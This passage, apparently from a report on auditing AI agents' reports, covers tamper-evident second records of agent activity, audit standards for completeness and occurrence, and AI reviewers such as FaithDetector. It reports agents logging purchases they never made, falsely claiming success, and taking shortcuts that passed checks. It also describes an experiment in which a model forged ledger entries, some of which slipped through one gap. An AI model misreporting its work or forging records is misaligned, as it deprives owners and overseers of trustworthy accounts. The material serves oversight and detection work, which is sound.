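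In the 28 dishonest aider runs, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented statements. The researchers knew in advance what was false in those runs, so they also ran a stricter test with GPT-5.5 and three harnesses. They finalised all the rules and exemptions before creating any records, then altered one item in each of 66 records. The software examined one copy of a record at a time, because an auditor would have no original to compare it with.

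It reported 64 of the 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. It did not wrongly report an invented or altered item in any of the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were real because SWE-agent's tool calls were missing.

A check that never raises a false alarm may be too lax. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records from this test and an earlier one with ledgers from different runs, and the software flagged all 199.

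Giving the ledger to the AI readers helped much less. In the 140 original runs, the share in which they identified the fault changed by two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues did not ask the readers to use the ledger to look for alterations, and they might do better if asked, but a mechanical comparison looks better on the results so far.

### Misses, false alarms and cost

One of the two misses was a change to the last test result of a run. The harness did not need to send that result back to the model, so the ledger contained no copy of its text. The second writer had recorded only the exit code, which shows whether the test program reported success or failure. A second writer can check only what passes through the points where it records. The other miss was a single omission.

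The researchers later ran the same test on two more harnesses without changing the rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or altered items in 56 clean records. The count of 52 is less firm because it relies on a corrected reading of one harness's format. The scoring program chosen in advance misread that format and found only three of the harness's eight omissions, while the corrected reading found all eight.

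False alarms were a serious problem in an earlier test. The comparison flagged 109 of 115 altered records from runs with a DeepSeek model, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, which is harmless. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one.

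The researchers had written some of those exemptions after reading the records, so the lower figure may be too favourable. The later result of no false alarms in 84 records is therefore more convincing. A business that starts comparing records should expect to adjust its rules too. It can do this on old records, but it should stop changing the rules before using new records to estimate how often they fail.

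Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and the contents of the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. The other 35 passed because of a single gap in the rules. The researchers closed the gap with a one-line repair after the first of two rounds, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second. But the stricter rules also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rules had passed.

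A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. To test this, the researchers inserted software that changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the record. The model's side of the ledger then contained the false results too, but the other side contained the test programs' exit codes. These exposed the change in all 11 runs where it took place, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. So in addition to the record of exchanges between the harness and the model, a second writer needs to record what happens outside them.

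An operator with full control of the second writer could rewrite the ledger, so in the test with 84 clean records, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies. The provider had kept all 708 exchanges with the model, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of 426 of 584 exchanges. These also matched, but the other 158 had no outside check.

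The provider's copy covers only messages to and from the model. It is also less independent when the provider runs the business. Anthropic supplied the model for the vending machine in its own office, so the messages it stored could not have served as an outside check on Anthropic.

The ledger needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. The researchers' implementation took up 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system saved every copy. Routing each message through the second writer added about a millisecond.

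All these results come from programming tasks that lasted no more than seven minutes. The same team designed the alterations and the checks, and each altered record contained only one change. An agent that runs a shop for months would use many more services, and some of them might not have a second writer.

### Second writers for a business

Other organisations already record much of what a shop does, which gives it one advantage over a programming project. The shop's owner often only needs to collect these records rather than build a new system.

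| What the agent does | Possible second writer | What its record can show | What its record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier or refunds a customer | Bank or payment processor | The amount, the time and the account | Whether the payment was justified |
| Sends an email | Mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through | The recipient, the time and the text | Whether the text was true |
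| Reports a delivery | Door sensor and the courier's records | Whether the door opened and the courier handed over a parcel | What was in the parcel |
| Looks up a supplier's prices | Web gateway that all the agent's browsing passes through | Which pages it opened | Whether the prices affected its choice |

Suppose the coffee shop's agent has logged refunds to Ali, Beth, Carl and Dina, while the payment processor lists refunds to Ali, Beth, Dina and Ed. Searching the agent's log for each of the processor's entries shows that Ed's refund is missing. Searching the processor's list for each of the agent's entries shows that Carl never got his money. An owner who worries only about unauthorised spending might skip the second search and leave Carl waiting. Vendo, the Andon Labs agent, recorded purchases it had not made, and the second search would have caught this before the night of its last-minute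 order.

Ordinary business records do not match as exactly as two copies of a message. A payment processor may deduct its fee and combine several days' sales into one payout. Even when a payout covers a single day, £600 of sales on Sunday may reach the bank as £588 on Tuesday. A rule that requires equal amounts on the same day would flag every such payout. The owner can instead use transaction numbers to match each sale to the processor's list, then check that the payout equals the total of those sales minus the agreed fee.

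The second writer's record also has to reach the owner without passing through the agent. A bank statement is good evidence if the owner downloads it from the bank, but if the agent downloads it and attaches it to the Monday report, the owner is relying on the agent again. The agent also should not have administrator rights over the mail gateway or be able to edit the door sensor's history.

The test with false test results suggests also checking whether the messages in a log are true. If a supplier emails the shop to say that it has delivered 40 kg of beans, the mail gateway can confirm that the email arrived, and the agent can truthfully report that the supplier confirmed the delivery. But the supplier may be wrong, so the owner needs evidence of the delivery itself, such as a member of staff weighing the bags.

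To check the claim that the agent compared three suppliers, the owner could set up a web gateway at little cost that logs the agent's visits to websites. If the log showed visits to only one supplier's site, and the agent had no other way to get prices, the claim would be false. Visits to all three sites would support the claim but not prove that the agent compared the prices. How an auditor should judge such a claim depends on exactly what the owner wants to know.

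### Privacy, retention and keys

A second writer creates another copy of whatever it records, which for a shop may include customers' addresses, complaints about their health and messages between staff. Brömme recommends keeping sensitive content in the organisation's own controlled storage and sending only fingerprints outside. He also suggests matching the effort to the risk, so that a routine message between agents can wait for the next batch, while a payment or a human approval may need its own immediate checkpoint.

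An auditor who needs to see a few entries should not have to see all of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that encrypts each event with its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. The auditor can still confirm that those three belong to the original log. However, the individual keys come from one key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains it can read every event in the batch.

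Logs may also contain passwords and other secrets, which someone has to remove before sharing the logs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system adds a signed statement that a secret has been removed, without revealing what it was. In one test, the software removed all 14 kinds of planted passwords and keys and kept nine harmless look-alikes. The software's rules had been repaired before that test, so the result does not show how it would handle unfamiliar secrets.

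Deletion is awkward in a log that is supposed to be permanent. If a customer asks the coffee shop to erase their details, removing the entry would break the hash chain. Kodathala's method is to store the content in encrypted form and erase only that part, leaving the row and its fingerprint in place so that the chain still verifies. Another method is to destroy the encryption key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the operator must destroy the batch key too, since the system could otherwise use it to recreate the key for the single event. If other events in the batch still matter, the operator must first protect them with a new key. The researchers do not claim that destroying the keys would satisfy privacy law everywhere.

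Fingerprints take up little space and reveal little, so Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping them for years, even if the content is deleted sooner. But a fingerprint is useful only to someone who still has the content to compare it with. If the shop deletes its emails after six months and a customer sues after a year, the fingerprints will prove that a record existed but not what it contained. The owner should keep the content for as long as a dispute is likely to arise, subject to any legal minimum or maximum.

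The second writer may keep its records for a different length of time than the shop does. If the mail gateway deletes its history after 30 days and the owner compares records every three months, two-thirds of the emails will have no gateway record to compare against. The owner has to either compare the records before any are deleted or save a copy.

The owner also needs to decide who can add, read and delete entries. The agent and its harness should have none of these powers over the second writer's record. Kodathala keeps the log on a computer the agent has no credentials for, but notes that someone with full access to that computer could rewrite everything, and only a checkpoint held elsewhere would reveal it. Brömme suggests separating duties between people and, for important keys, requiring several holders to sign together. Joint signing protects against one dishonest or careless holder,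 but not against several who cooperate.

A small shop can use a simple arrangement in which the bank and the payment processor control their own records, the owner has the only administrator password for the mail gateway, and the accountant receives the nightly checkpoint. This may not be enough if the shop later wants to use its records to persuade a lender, because the owner then has an interest in what the records show. The lender could ask the bank to send it statements directly, and could receive the checkpoints itself from the start of the loan.

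These choices have to come before the work begins, because a checkpoint created today cannot show that last month's log is unaltered. Sardianos and colleagues propose that the operator sign and publish, in advance, a list of the channels it records, the channels it knows it does not record, and how long it will keep the records. For the coffee shop, the list might state that the bank records all payments and that nobody records phone calls. If a supplier later disputes a price agreed by phone, an investigator will not mistake the call's absence from the log for a deletion.

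## How an auditor tests a claim in an AI's report

Even when an owner has records that the agent cannot alter, someone has to work out what they prove about the agent's report. Financial auditors have the same task with a company's accounts. Most of the reasoning in their standards also applies to an AI manager's report, although the standards were not written for that purpose.

### Two tests in opposite directions

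*Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy, 2020) treats a set of accounts as a series of assertions, many of them implicit. For example, a company that publishes a sales figure asserts that those sales took place and that it has left none out. The standard is the Philippine version of ISA 315, which was written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt.

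Auditors therefore test the figure for both occurrence and completeness. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the ISA 315 wording, under which occurrence means that the recorded sales happened and belong to the company. Another shop's genuine sale would therefore fail the occurrence test.

An auditor tests occurrence by looking for outside evidence of entries in the report, and completeness by looking in the report for items of outside evidence. Together, the two tests make up a reconciliation. An auditor who starts only from the report can check every entry and still miss something that was left out. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on evidence, gives the example of a company that may have understated what it owes. Checking the debts it has recorded doesn't help, so the auditor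 should look instead at suppliers' statements, unpaid invoices, later payments and unmatched delivery records.

Accountants and engineers also use the word "integrity" differently. In ISA 315, the integrity of information covers its completeness, accuracy and validity, while an engineer who vouches for a log's integrity usually means only that nobody has changed it. A lender told that an agent's log "has integrity" should ask which the speaker means.

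### Which evidence to trust

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* ranks evidence in much the same way as the Irish text. In general, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand, and when it is an original rather than a copy.

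IAASA also ranks written evidence above spoken evidence, and prefers a note made during a meeting to a later spoken account of it. An AI agent puts everything in writing, so an auditor also has to consider when each record was made. The log entry from Wednesday is like the note from the meeting, while the Monday page, though written, is closer to the later account.

An owner who asks the agent whether it really compared three suppliers is making what auditors call an inquiry. Under both standards, inquiry alone is not normally enough to show that a figure is free of serious error. Auditors have stronger methods, such as getting written confirmation directly from a third party or repeating a calculation. Repeating the calculation would have caught the wrong revenue gap that Seymour Cash announced at Anthropic's vending business.

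Auditors often need lists that the client's systems produce. Suppose an auditor asks the coffee shop's agent for all of March's refunds and picks 20 to check. If the agent left the eleventh refund off the list, the auditor cannot pick it. When auditors rely on such information, both standards therefore require them to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete, and to decide whether it is detailed enough for their purpose. The PCAOB lets them test either the information itself or the controls over it.

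A further American rule applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over receiving and keeping it. If an agent attaches a bank statement to its report, the simplest test is to get a second copy from the bank.

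Some activity leaves nothing to inspect outside the computer. ISA 315 gives the example of a telephone company, where nobody can observe the calls afterwards, so the auditor tests the controls that capture calls and pass them to the billing system. An agent's web browsing is similar. Before relying on a web gateway's log, the coffee shop's auditor could open a few known pages through the gateway and check that each one appears in the log.

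The international rules on audit evidence may soon become stricter. IAASB (2026) has proposed new versions of ISA 500 and two related standards, and comments are due by 15 December 2026. At present auditors must "consider" how reliable information is. Under the proposal they would have to evaluate its reliability, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. They would judge the information on whichever of five attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

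IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final texts. They would apply to accounting periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so the current rules will probably remain in force into 2029. The IAASB also decided against rules for particular technologies, so the final texts are unlikely to include a chapter on AI agents.

### What to settle before reading the records

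Before accountants agree to check a company's statement, they ask whether there are suitable criteria for judging it and whether they can get the evidence. Zhao and colleagues adapt this practice to statements about AI agents. For an agent, the auditor needs the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the required records with a named writer for each, and the rule for judging the claim.

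Everyone involved has to agree on these before looking at the records. Otherwise, an operator who learns of an unapproved payment to a cleaner could say that the claim covered only payments to suppliers.

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records show that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the auditor has evidence that the records include every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

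The first two verdicts require very different amounts of evidence, because these claims have the form "every action in scope met the policy". One in-scope action that broke the policy is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor has to show that their records cover every in-scope action that took place, and that all of those actions met the policy.

Suppose the coffee shop's agent made 400 refunds above £50 and the auditor has seen 399, all with prior approval. The claim that the owner approved every one still lacks support, because the remaining refund may have been made without approval. If the auditor had seen only that refund, and it had no approval, the claim would have failed.

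It is harder to prove that nobody gave an approval than to prove that a payment went to the wrong person. The auditor has to know that the approval log is complete for the period, because the approval might have been in a lost part of the log.

### What agents change

Zhao and colleagues identify three conditions that auditors already apply but that agents make harder to meet. One is coverage, which requires a second record of each relevant action or some other way to rule out an unrecorded violation. An agent's log doesn't come with a second record by default.

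An auditor also tests whether an action was authorised. An agent often keeps the record of its own approvals, so a log entry that the owner clicked "yes" is partly the agent's own claim. The approval should come from a system the agent does not control and include the details that determine what the action does. For a payment, these are the amount, the payee and the account.

The last condition is to check a log's completeness separately from its integrity.

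They prove that if the independent records fall short on one of these points, no sound rule can return "supported". A sound rule is one that is never wrong in any history consistent with the records. The proofs work the same way as the example of the ten and eleven refunds. For authorisation, they take a history in which the owner approved a payment and change only that fact. The agent's log still contains an approval, and the independent records also stay the same because they never covered the owner's approval. Any rule based on these records must give both histories the same verdict, so it cannot return "supported" without being wrong in the second.

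The proofs assume that the agent may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Real agents sometimes do, as when Vendo recorded purchases it had not made. Any claim that the proofs rule out is still ruled out, because the ability to invent entries only adds to the possible histories. But contradictions become less reliable. If an agent's log contains an invented payment with no approval, an auditor who relies on that log would wrongly conclude that the shop broke its policy. The auditor should confirm with the bank that the money left.

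### The email case

The worked example is the imaginary firm whose mail gateway recorded one more email than its agent's log. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. A separate authorisation server stores the approvals.

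The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Customers who read only the original statement might not expect either.

One of the emails passes because the records from the agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway match. For another, the agent's log has a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval, so that email contradicts the whole March claim. The firm lost the server's log for the hour of a later email when it moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether that email had an approval. The auditor also can't judge the extra email at the gateway until another record shows who sent it.

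Zhao and colleagues invented these records for teaching and have not tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### An invented gift shop

This example is also invented. An AI agent runs an American gift shop with one human employee, who serves customers and looks after the cash drawer. In its report for March, the agent states that the shop made 1,030 sales, worth $41,200, all paid for by card. It also includes a list of deliveries, which it describes as complete, and states that the shop made no refunds to cards.

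An auditor gets a list of payments directly from the shop's only card processor. It contains 1,004 sales worth $40,160. The auditor also asks every supplier for a statement. One statement includes a $900 delivery on 27 March that is missing from the agent's report, and the employee's signature is on the delivery note.

| Claim in the report | What the auditor found | Verdict | Record that settles it, or would settle it |
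|---|---|---|---|
| The shop made 1,030 sales worth $41,200 | Card payments for only 1,004 sales worth $40,160 | Undecidable until someone explains the cash sales | Cash counts, bank deposits and a stock count |
| Customers paid for every sale by card | 26 sales with no card payment | Contradicted | The processor's list for March and early April |
| The list of deliveries is complete | Another delivery, worth $900 | Contradicted | The supplier's statement and the signed delivery note |
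| The shop made no refunds to cards | No refunds on the processor's list | Supported | The processor's full list of refunds |

The sales totals differ by 26 sales and $1,040, but the totals alone don't show how many of the agent's entries lack a payment. If the agent had invented 30 sales and left out four real ones, the number of sales would also differ by 26. So the auditor matches transaction numbers and finds that all 1,004 payments have an entry in the agent's sales list, and that the other 26 entries have no payment.

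Those 26 might be card sales from late on 31 March that the processor dated 1 April. The auditor checks the processor's records for the first three days of April and finds none of them. The claim that customers always paid by card therefore fails, whether the customers paid in cash or the agent made the sales up.

The claim about total sales depends on which of these happened. If the shop spent no cash during the month, its cash takings are the money it banked, plus the cash in the drawer at the end, minus the cash there at the start. Suppose the bank received $1,000, and the employee counted $200 at the start of March and $240 at the end:

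$1,000 + $240 − $200 = $1,040

This equals the gap, so it is good evidence that the 26 sales took place. If the calculation had come to $940, the auditor could not have decided whether the claim was true, because the missing $100 could have come from theft, wrong change or invented sales.

Even the matching figure does not prove that there were only 1,030 sales. The employee could have sold a vase for cash, kept the money and never recorded the sale. To check for this, the auditor could count the stock and compare it with what should be left according to the recorded purchases and sales. The auditor would first have to add the unreported delivery to the agent's list of purchases, because the extra stock could otherwise hide the missing vase.

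The auditor could have checked every delivery on the agent's list and found nothing wrong. The auditor found the $900 delivery only by starting with the suppliers. The signed note matters too, since a supplier can bill for goods it never sent.

The error overstates the shop's profit only if the shop has sold the goods, in which case their cost is missing and the profit is $900 too high. If the goods are still on the shelf, the report understates the stock by $900 and, if the shop has not paid for them, its debts by the same amount. The stock count and the bank statement would show which is the case.

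Both audit standards require an auditor who finds such a conflict to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. Here the auditor might check deliveries in other months and whether anything else the agent ordered is missing.

Zhao and colleagues leave aside materiality, the question of whether an error is large enough to matter, so under their rule one forgotten parcel contradicts a claim that a list is complete. Under ISA 315, by contrast, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that people base on the accounts. The standard gives the example of cash in a supermarket, which is easy to steal but usually too small a sum for auditors to treat as a significant risk. The gift shop's unexplained $1,040 is about 2.5% of its reported sales, which the owner may accept but a lender may not. The owner and lender can put a tolerance in the decision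 rule, provided they agree on it before anyone knows the size of the error.

### Separation of duties

An agent that spends a business's money should not also approve the spending, record it and reconcile the records. If the gift shop's agent had done all four jobs, it could have ordered the $900 of goods and made all its records match by logging an approval, leaving the delivery off its list and reporting that the list agreed with the log.

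Taking each job away from the agent adds a different check. If the owner approves orders in a separate system, that system records the $900 order. If the accounting software takes its entries directly from the bank, any payment for the goods appears there whether or not the agent logs it. If a bookkeeper does the reconciliation, someone other than the agent sees the mismatch and decides what to do about it.

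The approval also has to match the payment. An entry that reads "owner approved supplier order" could apply equally to a $600 order or a $900 one. If the approval includes the amount and the payee's account, the payment system can refuse any payment that differs.

An owner who has to approve every small purchase may start to accept requests without reading them. Zhao and colleagues recommend approving a defined batch instead. For example, the owner might approve a list of ten orders on Monday, each with its supplier and maximum price, and an auditor could still check every payment against that list.

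Assigning the four jobs to four agents helps only if each has its own login and none can use another's. Agents on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so a person or a fixed program should do at least the approving and the reconciling. In a shop with no staff, the owner can do both, since they have little reason to hide spending from themselves. A lender would be less convinced by this and would want someone else to do the reconciling.

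### What the records cannot settle

A complete approval log can show that someone signed in as the owner and approved a $900 payment but, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, not what that person understood. If the approval came four seconds after a request with a ten-page contract attached, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether the owner had read the contract, though the owner might have seen it the day before.

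Motive is also difficult to establish. IAASA accepts that auditors may find little evidence of managers' intentions, and suggests looking at whether they carried out their stated plans in the past, what reasons they give and whether they are able to do what they propose. An auditor can also compare an agent's past plans with its actions. However, coding agents often abandon planned steps without any sign of a hidden purpose, so the comparison is better evidence of reliability than of motive. The gift shop's records prove that the report omitted the delivery, but the agent may have either hidden it or lost track of it.

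Whether an agent followed a policy sometimes depends on the meaning of what it wrote. The mail gateway's log can show that the agent sent a customer's complaint to a supplier, but someone has to read the email to decide whether it contained enough detail to identify the customer.

A reported test score can be correct and still mislead, which matters if agents run a laboratory. Zhao and colleagues reran their own test of methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need, and got the same output, character for character. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, one method scored 0.654, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. The test used six sources of data, and on two of them the method did slightly worse than flagging every agent. An auditor who repeated the test could confirm the score but would learn little about how the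 method would do on other agents.

To test the claim that the coffee shop's agent compared three suppliers, the owner has to decide what "compared" means. It might mean that the agent opened the current price lists of three named suppliers before it renewed the contract, which an auditor could check in the web gateway's log. If the owner wants more, they could require the agent to file a table of the three suppliers' prices, delivery times and minimum orders before it places the order. An auditor could then check each figure against the suppliers' lists and confirm that the table was filed before the order. The owner would have to ask someone who knows coffee whether the agent chose the best beans for the shop, because that is a matter of judgement.

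## People and AI models as reviewers

Some checks on an agent's report only require comparing a list from the bank with one from the agent. Others require someone to read and interpret the log, and the coffee shop's log may contain 3,000 tool calls for a single day. The owner could read part of it, pay another person to read it, or have an AI model read all of it.

### People who check finished work

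In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology lab. The lab was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

In one task, an agent had data from videos of fruit flies near a small light. It had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. The agent's answers fell within the range the lab had set as correct, so it passed. When the team looked at how it had worked, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

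The coffee shop's agent might take a similar shortcut and estimate the week's wasted milk by measuring Monday's and multiplying by seven. In a typical week, a stock count would roughly agree with the estimate. The owner would discover the shortcut only by reading the log, or by counting the stock in a week when Monday was unusual.

Reading the log is slow even for simple work. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them all to check the two-city answer would take half an hour. The reader might still not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or changed its approach.

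Asking the agent what it did would be quicker, but Passi and Singh advise against relying on its answer, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They propose that developers let a reader click on part of a report and see the steps that produced it. At the coffee shop, clicking on "three suppliers" would bring up the price lists the agent had opened. This would save the owner a long search, although the harness, rather than the agent, would need to supply the links.

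### Watching and steering

A person who watches an agent work can stop it before a mistake causes damage, but they have to understand each step as fast as the agent takes it. The biologists instead looked for a few signs that would quickly reveal a serious problem.

One task was to identify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate as the fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rose together, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

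The plot was less useful for catching another error. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the lines still alternate and the plot looks plausible. A chart of the coffee shop's sales would have the same weakness. The owner would notice a missing day, but probably not that the agent had recorded every sale under the following day's date.

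People can also prevent some errors by steering, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The biologists disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Detailed instructions might supply so much of the method that a test would no longer measure the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

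A shop owner, unlike someone running a test, has no reason to hold back useful detail. If the owner instructs the agent to open three named price lists before each order, the agent is more likely to compare prices, and a reviewer knows what to look for. But the owner cannot foresee every task, and writing instructions for all of them would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

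Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button, for example, is of little use if the supervisor cannot tell when to press it. Without these conditions, the supervisor may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A barista would be in this position if the owner named them as the agent's supervisor but they could not open the log or block a payment.

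The lab was a favourable setting for human review because its staff were experts in the subject and examining the agents' work was part of their job. Even so, an agent's wrong method at first passed their test.

### Trusting a reliable agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. Passi and Singh suggest that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. In Financial Reporter's *AI can check the file, but it can't judge the advice*, a compliance specialist similarly expects financial advisers to check AI-written meeting notes less often as the AI improves, though most still read them before filing.

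These are judgements from experience, and neither source measures the effect, but the reasoning is plausible. If half of the coffee shop's Monday pages contained an error, an owner who checked every page would find one about every two weeks. If one page in 50 did, the owner would find about one a year, and might reasonably wonder whether the other 49 checks were worth the time. An owner who then stopped checking could not tell if the error rate rose again after a change of model.

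Reviewers can also become too used to the people whose work they check. The compliance specialist ran an in-house team that reviewed advisers' files, and worried that the team had stopped questioning the firm's habits. The specialist sent samples of the files to several outside consultancies, which reviewed them without seeing the team's conclusions, and then compared the results. An owner could use the same method to check a bookkeeper who has read the same agent's reports for a year.

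Paying attention is not enough for reviewers to reliably catch false records. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, volunteers who knew that a record might be false flagged only 37% of the altered ones.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

An AI reviewer can read every report without getting bored. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and checks reports written by coding agents.

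FaithDetector takes a report and the log of the preceding work. It identifies the claims that can be checked against the log, then checks each one. Its instructions draw on the researchers' classification of false claims, so it checks, for example, whether a successful test applied to the current version of the program. It labels each claim "faithful" or "unfaithful" and gives the relevant passage, the evidence and a reason. Its input includes nothing from after the report, so it cannot use a user's complaint to identify an error.

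In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector found that the saved code instead had a button for loading more.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with a simpler method on 419 reports from real programming sessions. The simpler method gave the same model the same logs, but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The scores cover 2,356 claims for which the researchers could decide on the right answer.

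| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims that it did not flag | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision, P, and recall, R, in a way that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 percentage points over the simple question is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.71 to 15.49.

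Converted to counts, the percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims. Asking the simple question caught 289, missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78 faithful claims. An owner who asks a good model whether anything in the report looks wrong may therefore miss about two in five unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector raised some false alarms because its standard of evidence was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

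Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's verdicts, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. They also did not test which part of the method produced the improvement. FaithDetector compares a report only with the agent's log, so it cannot find a refund that the harness never recorded. Yang and colleagues recommend it as an aid to a human reviewer, who should check the evidence before making an important decision.

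### Judges that trust a confident ending

Other AI reviewers have done much worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task when it has not. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so the result does not depend on what the agent said.

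Advani had five AI models judge about 200 runs in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely claimed success. He scored each judge by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's final message. Neither telling the judges exactly what the agent should have done nor asking them to go through the run turn by turn raised the best score.

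The judges appeared to treat confident wording as evidence of success. Three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. When Advani compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure, the judges consistently rated the honest runs as more suspicious. The honest agents had indeed failed, but a company that rewarded its agents according to these judgements would encourage them to hide failure.

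A much simpler program did better. It counted words and word pairs in the agent's final message and learned from labelled examples which combinations went with false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. However, a version trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business to recover. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the word counters and the AI judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. A program that checks only wording is useful for deciding which reports to examine first, but it cannot establish whether a refund went through.

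Confident wording does not always persuade a judge. Yang and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons against real answers. An irrelevant answer is presumably easier to reject than one that describes a plausible refund.

The gap between FaithDetector and Advani's judges could come from the model or the instructions. FaithDetector uses a much newer model, and it has to find evidence for each claim, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole run. FaithDetector and the simple question got different results with the same model, which suggests that the instructions matter. But the two studies also used different tasks and different standards of truth, so nobody can say how Advani's judges would have scored with FaithDetector's instructions.

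### Why most flags can be wrong

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the readers Dai and colleagues tested, flagged 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. If an organisation gave it 1,000 records, 20 of them altered, it would flag about ten of the altered records (49% of 20) and 49 of the others (5% of 980). About 17% of the flags, ten out of 59, would be right.

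The reviewer is no worse than it was in the experiment, where half of the records were altered. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because there are so many more clean records to misjudge. With p as the share of altered records, c as the share of them that the reviewer catches, and f as the share of clean records that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is:

pc/(pc + (1 − p)f)

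| Altered records among 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 200 | 98 | 40 | 71% |
| 500 | 245 | 25 | 91% |

If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each flag, the 59 flags will take almost 15 hours. That may be worthwhile to find ten altered records, and investigating all 1,000 records would take 250 hours. But the person might find nothing in the first dozen flags and stop taking the rest seriously.

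The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a record is unaltered. About ten of the 941 records that the reviewer did not flag are altered (1.1%), while the chance that any given record was altered was 2% before the review.

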